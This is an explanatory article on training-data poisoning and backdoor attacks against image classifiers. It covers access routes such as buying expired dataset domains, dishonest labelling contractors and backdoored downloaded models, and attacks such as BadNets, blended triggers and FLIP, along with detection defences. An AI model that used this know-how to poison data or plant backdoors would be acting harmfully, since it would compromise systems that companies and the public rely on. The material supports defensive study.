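# Training-data poisoning in enterprise computer vision

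## How image classifiers learn and who can reach their training data

In a training-data poisoning attack, the attacker alters, adds or relabels some of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. A company that trains on those examples produces a model with a fault the attacker chose. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that the vast majority of poisoning research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Companies use these classifiers for tasks such as inspecting products on a production line and matching faces to staff badges.

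### From labelled images to a decision

A classifier is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To train it, a company needs a dataset of images, each with a label that names its class. The training program runs a batch of images through the network, compares the answers with the labels, computes an error score called the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process over the whole dataset many times. Poisoning is possible because the program adjusts the parameters to fit false labels just as it does true ones.

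Most of the network's layers turn an image into features, a list of numbers. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features. A small last part uses the features to pick a class. Many companies do only a little of the training themselves. They download a pre-trained encoder, a network that someone else has trained on other data to produce useful features, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own smaller dataset. In the version that Cinà and colleagues describe, only the last part changes, and the downloaded layers that produce the features stay the same.

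Before deploying the model, the company tests it on labelled images kept out of training and counts how many the model classifies correctly.

### Three goals and two kinds of label

Take a factory that photographs metal parts and trains a classifier to inspect them. It has 100,000 labelled images in 10 classes of 10,000 each: one class for sound parts and nine for different defects, such as cracks. (A real line would turn out far more sound parts than cracked ones, but equal classes keep the arithmetic simple.)

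Someone who wants to harm the factory could mount an availability attack, which lowers the model's overall accuracy, so that good parts are scrapped and bad ones pass until nobody relies on the system. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen images, such as a photo of one particular cracked casing. Those images don't have to be altered to fool the model. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model output the attacker's target class when an image contains a trigger and classify normally otherwise. For example, a dishonest supplier might use a small dot of blue paint as the trigger and "sound" as the target class, so that the model labels every part with the dot as sound.

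*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test images. This is usually right, because someone has to add the trigger to the test image. But *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) shows an exception in which the trigger is a feature that some ordinary images already have, so the attacker only needs to choose one of those images.

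The supplier can poison the labels as well as the pictures. In a dirty-label attack, he paints the dot onto photographs of cracked parts and changes their labels to "sound". The BadNets experiments of 2017 worked this way. Anyone who opens such a file can see that the label is wrong. To avoid this weakness, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explored clean-label attacks, in which the label fits what a person sees. The obvious method is to put the dot only on photographs of parts that really are sound. This was ineffective in that paper's tests because the network could already classify those pictures by their ordinary features, without learning to rely on the dot, so a clean-label attack needs more than the dot. Vassilev and colleagues add that clean-label attacks typically require more poisoned examples, but judge them the more realistic threat.

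### Counting the poison and its effect

The training set D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)} contains N examples, where each x is an image and each y is its label. If an attacker alters M of them, the poison rate is M/N. For the factory, N is 100,000, so a poison rate of 1% means 1,000 altered images. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) notes that an attacker may also add examples instead of changing existing ones. Adding 1,000 images would give a poison rate of 1,000/101,000, or 0.99%, a difference that rarely matters at low rates.

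The clean-label attack in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) puts its trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so the size of that class limits how much of the dataset can be poisoned. The factory's 10,000 pictures of sound parts make up 10% of its data, so an attacker targeting that class could poison at most 10% of the dataset. Poisoning 1% of the whole dataset would mean altering 10% of the target class. Comparing published attacks therefore requires checking whether each poison rate is a share of the whole dataset or of the target class.

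Two further measures appear in nearly every experiment. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives them as probabilities. Let f be the trained model, T(x) the image x with the trigger added, and t the target class.

- Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for an ordinary test image x with true label y.
- Attack success rate is the probability that f(T(x)) = t. For a targeted attack, which has no trigger, it is the share of chosen images that the model misreads as the attacker wants.

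The second formula slightly overstates the attack's success when applied to the whole test set. A tenth of the factory's test pictures show sound parts, which are the target class, so a perfect model with no backdoor would already score 10%. A fair count excludes images in that class.

Suppose the factory tests its model on 10,000 new photographs, none with a blue dot. A backdoored model that gives the same answers as a clean model on every picture without a dot will have the same clean accuracy, say 97%, even if its attack success rate is 100%. Testing on ten times as many such photographs would not reveal the difference. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) concludes that accuracy on a validation or test set is not a reliable basis for detecting backdoors.

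A few stray triggers in the test set would hardly help reveal the backdoor. Five dotted, correctly labelled defective parts among the 10,000 could lower the measured accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the test's sampling error of about 0.17 points. Detection is even harder if the factory takes its test set from the same poisoned collection, because the dirty-label images carry the attacker's labels and the backdoor's answers count as correct.

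Availability attacks aim to cause a large loss of accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects them. A targeted attack is as hard to notice as a backdoor unless the test set happens to include the chosen picture.

### Altering images at test time

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still alter the pictures that the finished model receives. Researchers call this evasion, and they call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The model is still the one the company meant to train, but the attacker computes small changes that make it assign a picture to another class. To compute them, the attacker needs the model itself, a similar model to practise on, or permission to send many queries and read the answers.

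Planting a backdoor requires less knowledge of the classifier than evasion does, but more access to its training data. According to *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, the attacker needs no information about the classifier, only the ability to put a fairly modest number of poisoned samples into the training set. The same trigger, such as a dot of paint, should then work on many parts without new computation for each one. Training a new model from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor but leaves evasion possible because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarial examples exist across a variety of model architectures.

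### Six ways into a company's vision model

Cinà and colleagues cite a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning, though that concern doesn't show who has access to training data. What an attacker can do depends on how they gain access. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, four of which involve building the model: control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and the source code. The other two are control of test inputs and the ability to query the model. The table lists the access routes and the capabilities each one gives an attacker.

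| Route | Images | Labels | Training code and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped images | Those on sites the attacker controls | Only if the company takes labels from the site | No |
| Labelling contractor | No | Yes, for the contractor's share | No |
| Customer uploads | New ones only | Only if the customer's own report supplies the label | No |
| Insider | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |
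| Outsourced training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downloaded model | None of the company's own | None of the company's own | Parameters, before fine-tuning |

**Scraped images.** *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the creators of data from the hosts, who store it and may not know that it belongs to any dataset, and the aggregators, who define the collection without necessarily storing it. If an aggregator publishes only a list of web addresses, the images at those addresses can change. An attacker can buy one or more expired domains on the list, gaining control of part of the dataset, and supply different images to the next company that downloads it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, credits Will Pearce with presenting this tactic at the Black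 Hat security conference in 2023. Few people post photographs of the factory's parts, so this attack would reach its classifier mainly through a pre-trained encoder that somebody else built from web images.

**Labelling contractors.** According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, many companies pay outside firms to label their images and consider this safe because a few wrong labels barely affect accuracy. The paper's attack exploits this tolerance. The attacker looks for a feature that only some of the training images have and labels those images as the backdoor class. For example, a contractor to the factory might label parts photographed with a certain reflection as "sound".

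*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) goes further with FLIP, a method that plants a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the company's training images. In one example, the trigger is four patches in the corners of the picture. The attacker first trains "expert" models that have the backdoor. He then searches for labels for the clean images that would make a model trained on them follow the same path of parameter changes as the experts. Finally, he converts the result into ordinary wrong labels on the highest-scoring images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) points out that label auditors cannot assume the poisoned images belong to one class or share one label, because each gets whichever wrong class the experts favour. The same paper mentions that attackers can also poison labels through knowledge distillation, in which a company trains its model on labels that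 another model has produced.

**Customer uploads.** Many systems keep learning after release. If the factory's customers send in photographs of faulty deliveries and the factory adds them to the next training run, a customer can add poisoned images but cannot alter the existing ones. Most of the documented attacks in Vassilev and colleagues follow this pattern, though none involves an image classifier. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016; spammers sent millions of emails to distort Gmail's filter; and somebody submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify it. All three attacks relied on the model being updated with what the attackers sent.

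**Insiders.** An employee may be able to edit images, labels, code or weights, depending on their permissions. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that ByteDance confirmed dismissing an intern for interfering with the training of its models. Social media posts described injected code and altered parameters and put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance called the rumoured losses seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. The case is evidence that a junior insider can reach a training system, although it is not an example of image poisoning.

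**Outsourced training.** A company short of computing power may hand its dataset to a third party and get a finished model back. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls this full control, because the attacker can interfere with every step of training and the company can examine only the result. The attacker must preserve the model's accuracy, since the company will check it, and this rules out an ordinary availability attack. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes this as the most common threat model but an unrealistic one, because such outsourcing is rare in practice and privileged access to a training pipeline would already be a catastrophic security failure. That objection is fair for attacks that depend on rewriting the training procedure, but weaker for those that need only data. *BackdoorBench*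 (2024), a benchmark with 20 attack methods, separates these two groups.

*Expose Before You Defend* (2024) describes two ways to attack through downloaded models. An attacker can upload his own backdoored model to a repository such as Hugging Face or GitHub, or he can infect a popular model and redistribute it. He never sees the factory's 100,000 images. If the factory then trains only the last part of the downloaded network, his features stay in the rest of it.

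### Before, during and after training

Defences can act before, during or after training, and *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines each stage by what the defender controls. Before training, the company holds the dataset and the training set-up and can search for suspicious examples and remove them. During training, it also controls the model, its weights and the training settings, so it can change the procedure to limit the influence of a small group of images. After training, it examines the finished model. Cinà and colleagues sort the methods of this last stage into inspecting the model for a backdoor, reconstructing the trigger, cleaning the model, and filtering incoming pictures that may carry a trigger. *BackdoorBench* treats filtering while the model is in use as a separate stage, but it belongs with the defences after training because training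 is over by then.

Where the factory can act depends on the attacker's route. It can act at all three of these points against poison that arrives through scraped images, bad labels or customer uploads. If it outsources training, cleaning the dataset first achieves little, because the trainer can add poison afterwards. If it downloads an encoder, the original training is already finished, so the factory can't intervene in it.

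Many defences that act after training also need a clean reference set, meaning examples that the defender trusts. *Expose Before You Defend* assumes a set of about 1% of the data, drawn from the same distribution as the training and test images, and calls this a standard assumption. For the factory, that is 1,000 pictures. If the factory drew them at random from a dataset with a 1% poison rate, about ten would be poisoned. An inspector who checked each label against its picture could catch the dirty-label ones, but the other poisoned pictures would have correct labels.

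## The first poisoning and backdoor attacks, 2004–2017

### Spam filters

Poisoning research began with e-mail, because a spam filter learns from messages that anybody can send. SpamBayes, a filter from the early 2000s, scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in ordinary mail. In 2004 several researchers padded spam with extra words to get it past such filters, and their results conflicted. According to the review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), random words worked against SpamBayes but not against another filter, CRM114. John Graham-Cumming tried two attacks on a third filter, POPFile, and reported in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that one failed and the other worked but was impractical. He also noticed that opinions about the danger seemed to depend on what people sold, with makers of word-statistics filters denying it and makers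 of other kinds affirming it.

A spam message padded with innocent words that gets past the filter is evasion. It becomes poisoning when the user marks the message as spam and the filter trains on it, because the innocent words then count as signs of spam. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made this side effect the purpose of the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes their dictionary attack, which uses messages containing a very large list of words. Training on these messages raises the spam score of every word on the list, so the filter starts to block legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes useless. A second, "focused" attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's tender, using spam that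 contains words the attacker guesses that message will include.

Nelson and colleagues also proposed defences, including RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which leaves out a training message if including it makes the filter less accurate. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that RONI blocked the dictionary messages completely, while focused attacks remained hard to stop because the attacker knows more about the target.

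### Calculating the most harmful image

The dictionary attack needs no calculation because adding more words does more damage. It is much less obvious what to add when the training data are images. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to find a single image that greatly increases a simple classifier's error rate.

A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide margin between that boundary and the nearest examples. Its loss is zero for an example that lies on the correct side and outside the margin, and grows steadily as the example moves the wrong way. The attacker wants to add one image x_c, with a fixed label y_c, so that the trained SVM makes as many errors as possible on new pictures. He cannot judge an image by itself, because the harm it does depends on the model that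 the victim will train with it. The problem therefore has two levels:

maximise over x_c: L_val(θ*(x_c)), where θ*(x_c) is the θ that minimises L_train(θ; D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)})

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and D for the clean training set. The second half of the line is the victim's ordinary training on D plus the poisoned image. In the first half, the attacker chooses the image that maximizes L_val, the trained model's loss on a validation set he has collected himself. Each time he changes a pixel, the parameters that minimize the victim's training loss change too.

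SVMs make this manageable because the trained boundary moves smoothly as one training point moves a little, provided the same examples stay on the margin and on the wrong side of it. Biggio and colleagues used this smoothness to derive a formula for the direction in which to change the pixels. The attacker starts with a picture from one class and gives it the other class's label. He trains the SVM with this picture included, computes the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, moves the picture a small step that way and trains again. He stops when another step barely raises the loss.

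They tested the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using pairs such as 7 and 1. They trained each SVM on 100 images. In the runs they show, adding a single altered image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same image before alteration, an ordinary digit with the wrong label, raised the error rate much less. In the altered images, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, and a 4 gained round smudges that made it look similar to a 0.

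A single poisoned image in a training set of 100 is already about 1% of the data, and the results varied considerably between random samples. The attacker also knows the victim's exact training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, though they suggest that he could use a substitute set from the same source. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) suggests that an attacker could gain access when a company retrains its classifier on data collected while the system is in use, as with customer uploads at the parts factory.

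### Removing outliers, and how far that helps

A single image that does so much damage ought to look unusual, so the first defence was to remove unusual examples before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied two rules for doing this in problems with two classes. The centre of class y, written μ_y, is the average of the class's feature vectors.

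- The sphere rule keeps an example (x, y) if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y, so it discards anything more than r_y away from the centre of its class.
- The slab rule draws a line between the two class centres and discards examples that lie too far from their own centre when measured along that line only.

Earlier researchers had tested such defences against whatever attacks they knew, which leaves open the chance of a better one. Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a ceiling on the damage from every attack that passes the filter. Let n be the number of clean examples, εn the number of poisoned ones, and F the set of examples that the filter lets through. For any parameters θ, the worst loss an attacker can cause is, approximately, at most

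U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss that θ has on any single point in F)

The θ that minimizes this sum gives the best ceiling. To find it, their program alternates between picking the point in F that the current model handles worst and adjusting the model to handle that point better. The points it picks form a usable attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the ceiling allows, no attacker can do much more damage. The reasoning assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter keeps the clean examples the model needs.

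When the filter knew the true class centres, it limited the damage on images. On the digits 1 and 7, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack tested pushed the error above 4%, even when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data. The calculated ceilings were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, however, poison amounting to 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker has far more ways to craft poison that passes the filter.

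In practice, a company doesn't know the true centres and has to compute them from data that may include the poison. Suppose a class has 1,000 points, of which 990 are clean and average out at zero, and ten are poisoned and all lie at distance 5 in the same direction. The computed centre is then (990 × 0 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.05. If the filter discards everything more than 5 from the centre, this shift hardly matters. But if 300 of the 1,000 points are poisoned, the centre moves by 1.5, and the filter accepts points up to 6.5 from the true centre on that side. The attacker can then move the poison out to 6.5, which shifts the centre further. If the attacker keeps doing this, the centre settles about 2.1 from its true position, with the poison at about 7.1.

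The experimental results match this calculation. When the filter used centres computed from the poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the image sets were resistant to attack with up to 5% poisoned data. At 30%, their attack raised the error to 40% on the digit images and 22% on the dog and fish images.

The certified ceiling limits average loss, not the loss on any one picture. Computing it requires clean data, so an engineer can use it to help choose a filter but not to show that a model already in use is safe. The proof also requires a convex loss, one where every local minimum is also the global minimum, which rules out neural networks. Researchers are still trying to extend such guarantees. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework for exact certificates that apply to standard,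 unmodified training.

About a year later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed how to get past five such filters, including the sphere and slab rules. Some filters judge a point by its neighbours, so the researchers placed poisoned points close together, where each one made the others look normal. Against filters that use class centres, they treated the filter's rule as a constraint and searched for the most harmful points that satisfied it. With 3% poison, they raised the error on a spam dataset from 3% to 24% and on the film reviews from 12% to 29%, even though the defender discarded 5% of every class. The older attacks they tried all failed against the same filters. The new attacks assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure. The poisoned points only had to get past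 software, so a person might still have spotted them.

### BadNets

A company that monitored its error rate would have noticed any of these attacks if it had succeeded. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described an attacker who instead wants a neural network to pass the customer's accuracy test and fail only when a trigger appears. The attack targets customers who outsource their training or download an already trained network.

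An outside trainer controls the whole training process, but Gu and colleagues mostly just poisoned the data. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies the attacker's label and added them to the training set. For some of the digit attacks, they also had to change training settings, such as the size of each parameter update, to get the network to fit the poisoned data. An attacker with access only to the data cannot change these settings.

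The first experiments used MNIST and a small network that classified 99.5% of the clean test digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. The single-pixel experiments covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. The network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. A harder version of the attack trained the network to add one to any digit with the trigger, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the average clean error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network trained on clean data. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, which is a large share by later standards.

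Gu and colleagues ran a more serious test on traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. The network had to find each sign in a photograph and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. They used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a sticky note on the sign. They labelled stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

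| Network | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues report that accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. That holds for the square and flower triggers, but accuracy fell by almost three points with the bomb. The loss was mainly in the speed-limit class, where accuracy fell twelve points with the bomb. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but only with some idea of how well a network without a backdoor would do.

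BadNets also reports a physical test, in which the researchers stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is little evidence of how reliably the attack would work on the road, but it showed that a trigger added digitally to training images could also work as a physical note.

In the last experiment, a customer downloads the backdoored American sign network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which are divided into five classes instead of three. The customer keeps the early layers and trains the later ones from scratch on clean Swedish images. On ordinary signs, the resulting network was 74.9% accurate, compared with 72.7% for a Swedish network built from a clean American one. On signs with the trigger, it was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. The backdoor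 therefore partly survived retraining on clean data. It still caused more mistakes on signs with the trigger, but no longer steered them to a class the attacker chose.

To strengthen the backdoor, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in the American network that became active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights feeding into these units by 20 before the customer downloaded the network. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the clean network, which is the headline result in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%. Multiplying the weights by 100 instead lowered accuracy to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on ordinary ones. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset cannot edit weights this way. Later attacks through reused models used better methods to keep the backdoor working after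 the customer's training.

### Blended triggers and a handful of faces

A few months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker with far less access in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker knows neither the network nor the training set and can only add a few labelled images, as an insider on a data collection team might. The target is a face recognition system, such as one that opens doors for staff. The network was trained on around 600,000 images of 1,283 people and was 97.83% accurate without poisoning.

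Their blended trigger covers the whole picture faintly. If k is the trigger image and x an ordinary photograph, the poisoned photograph is

αk + (1 − α)x

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the trigger shows. At α = 0.2 a person can make out a cartoon cat like a watermark, but has trouble noticing a pattern of random noise. The attacker can use a faint trigger in the training images, where somebody might look, and a stronger one later. With 115 poisoned images at α = 0.2, and noise at α = 0.5 when testing, 97.4% of triggered faces came out as the target person.

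An attacker standing at a door can't blend noise into his own face, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger. Pasting a medium-sized pair of purple sunglasses onto 57 training faces gave an attack success rate of about 90%. A combined version blended the glasses in faintly for training and showed them at full strength afterwards, and 57 images were enough for that version too. With large black-framed reading glasses, however, the combined attack succeeded only 7% of the time at 57 images, and it needed 577 images to pass 90% with every pair they tried. The clean accuracy of the networks poisoned with glasses stayed between 97.5% and 98%.

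The smallest attack needed five images. The attacker took one photograph of a face, made five copies with slight random noise and labelled them as somebody else. The network then misidentified that photograph and new noisy copies of it every time. The attack had no general trigger and is classed here as a targeted attack.

Fifty-seven poisoned images would be less than 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset but about 11% of an average target class, because the data averaged roughly 470 pictures per person. The factory's target class, sound parts, is one of ten classes with 10,000 pictures each, so its attacker should not expect 57 dotted pictures to have the same effect.

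The attack was harder to carry out with real glasses. Five friends of the researchers wore sunglasses and reading glasses and posed for 50 photographs from different angles. The attack worked only when the poisoned images included some real photographs as well as edited ones. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, it succeeded on every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, it did not succeed on every photograph even with 200 poisoned images.

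Chen and colleagues then tried the outlier filter on two of their attacks, the five-image one and the faintly blended glasses. They discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the average of the whole set, but none of these was poisoned. A face with faint glasses lies well within the ordinary spread of faces. Counting the images in each class didn't help either, because the counts already varied widely before the poisoning.

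Starting from a clean pre-trained network gave uneven protection. When only the network's last layer was trained on the poisoned data, the cartoon trigger needed 1,154 images to reach 93%, but the noise trigger needed only 11 to reach 99.9%. Five images were still enough for the targeted attack.

### Why a network learns the trigger

In the factory example, 10,000 of the 100,000 pictures show cracked parts. The dishonest supplier puts his blue dot on 1,000 of these and relabels them "sound". The other 9,000 have no dot and keep their correct label.

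A common loss for one picture is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the picture's label. Suppose the network has learned to recognise cracks but not the dot. On clean pictures it gives the right label a probability of 0.97, for a loss of 0.03 each. On the poisoned ones it detects a crack and gives the label "sound" a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of 4.6 each. The average loss is 0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.076. The poisoned pictures are 1% of the data but account for about 60% of the loss, so training can reduce the loss substantially by fitting them.

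The network could do so by treating cracks in general as less serious, but then it would get many of the 9,000 other cracked parts wrong. It could memorise the 1,000 poisoned pictures one at a time, but that takes many separate adjustments. Learning the dot is much easier because all 1,000 pictures share it, and each of them pushes the parameters in the same direction. Once the network gives "sound" a probability of 0.99 whenever it sees the dot, the poisoned pictures add almost nothing to the average loss, which drops to 0.03. Ordinary pictures have no dot, so clean accuracy hardly changes. In the digit networks of Gu and colleagues, some filters in the first layer appeared to detect only the trigger.

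The attack only works if the trigger is rare in clean data. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every ordinary digit image. If the factory's own inspectors already marked defective parts with blue paint, thousands of correct labels would contradict the supplier's 1,000 false ones.

A mislabelled picture of a crack without a dot conflicts with the correctly labelled examples around it, and the network can fit it only by getting some of those wrong. The older attacks worked this way, so they caused a visible loss of accuracy, and the earlier defences depended on that loss. From 2017, poisoning no longer had to cause it. RONI rejects examples that make a classifier less accurate, but a picture with the dot need not do so. Steinhardt and colleagues' upper bound applies to errors on ordinary images, so a backdoored network can stay below it while misreading every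 part that carries the dot. The detectors that researchers built in response had to look for traces of the trigger itself, in the training data or inside the trained network.

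## The first backdoor detectors, 2018–2019

In 2018 and 2019, researchers published defences for companies that hold the suspect training data and for companies that receive only a finished network. Five of these are still common baselines. *SoK* found that two of them, STRIP and fine-pruning, are the second and third most popular in the literature it reviewed.

### Outliers in feature space

The outlier filter of 2017 missed the faces with faint glasses. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also looked for outliers, but in the features of a network that had already learned the backdoor. Because the trigger reliably predicts the label, it should strongly affect these features, even if it is only a single pixel in the image.

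The defender needs the suspect training set and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images in a class, but no clean images. The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run the images of one class through it and record the features R(x) of each image from a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average R̄ from each set of features.
4. Find v, the direction in which the class varies most.
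5. Give each image the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Delete the images with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the limit. After doing this for every class, train a new network from scratch on what remains.

For example, a class of 100 images might have 95 clean images at 0 along v and five poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and each poisoned image scores (10 − 0.5)² = 90.25. With a limit of five, the defender deletes the seven highest-scoring images, which removes all five poisoned images and two clean ones.

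Now suppose that the clean images spread around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the poison is at 1 instead of 10. The average is 0.05, so each poisoned image scores about 0.90. Roughly 33 of the 95 clean images are further from the average than the poisoned images are, so they score higher. The seven images the defender deletes are then all clean, and the new network learns the backdoor again.

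When the groups overlap, v may also point the wrong way. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and lies at distance Δ from the clean images, it adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two groups. With 5% poison, this is 4.75 when Δ = 10 but less than 0.05 when Δ = 1. If lighting makes the images vary more than the poison does, v will align with the variation in lighting instead. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison and σ = 1, this condition requires Δ to be at least about 11. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work at smaller distances.

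They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks, with 5,000 training images per class. The attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one class, with a coloured pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Before cleaning, the attack success rate ranged from 74% to 99.9%. After one round of deletion and retraining, it was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which a network trained on clean data made the same mistake. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%.

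The method could disable a backdoor without removing every poisoned image. In the worst run it left 57 of 250 in the data, yet the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%. More poisoned images tended to remain in runs where the network had learned the trigger less well, which is consistent with a weak backdoor leaving a weak trace in the features. The same calculation applied directly to the pixels produced a signal too weak to detect.

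The defender doesn't know the target class, so the published algorithm deletes images from every class. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 250, it deletes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. At the factory, where the supplier relabelled 1,000 dotted images of cracked parts as "sound", it would delete 15,000 of the 100,000 images with a limit of 1,000.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures method on poisoned images whose features were close to those of the target class. The defender was assumed to know which class was poisoned, which made detection easier. The method flagged 135 of the 800 images in that class, but for most pairs of source and target classes, it caught none of the 100 poisoned images.

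### Two groups in one class

After the supplier's attack, the factory's "sound" class contains 10,000 pictures of sound parts and 1,000 of cracked parts with a dot. The network labels both "sound", but it recognises a sound part in the first and a crack plus a dot in the second. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for this difference. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues are a different group from the Chen and colleagues of the sunglasses attack.

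Their method also begins by training a network on the suspect data and needs no trusted images. The defender records the outputs of the last layer before classification for every training picture. Independent component analysis, a statistical technique, reduces these outputs to ten numbers per picture, because distances are less informative in thousands of dimensions. The defender then splits each class into two groups with k-means, a procedure that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

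K-means always produces two groups, including in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the split is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Retraining.** Train a new network without one of the groups, then classify the pictures left out. Let l be the number that receive their original label and p the number that receive the most common other class. A ratio l/p below 1 suggests poison. At the factory, a network that has never seen the dot should classify the dotted pictures as cracked.
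- **Size.** Poison should form a small group, while a clean class tends to split more evenly.
- **Silhouette score.** This compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. A higher score means that the two groups are more distinct.

Results from their experiments with digits and American traffic signs show how well each test distinguished poisoned classes from clean ones.

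| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, l/p | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 23.7 |
| Size of the smaller group | 15% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.11 |

Only the retraining test separated poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin. In one sign class, 30% of the pictures were poisoned and the smaller group held 29% of the pictures, almost the same share as in two of the clean digit classes. The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped. But retraining also takes the most computation, because the defender must train another network for each group in question.

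With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the method put 99.97% of pictures in the correct group, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered raw pixels. On traffic signs, it made no mistakes with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned. It was nearly as accurate when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, even though that class might have split by digit instead. Chen and colleagues think this is because the network never had to learn the differences between those three digits, but it did have to learn how the poison's original class differs from the target class.

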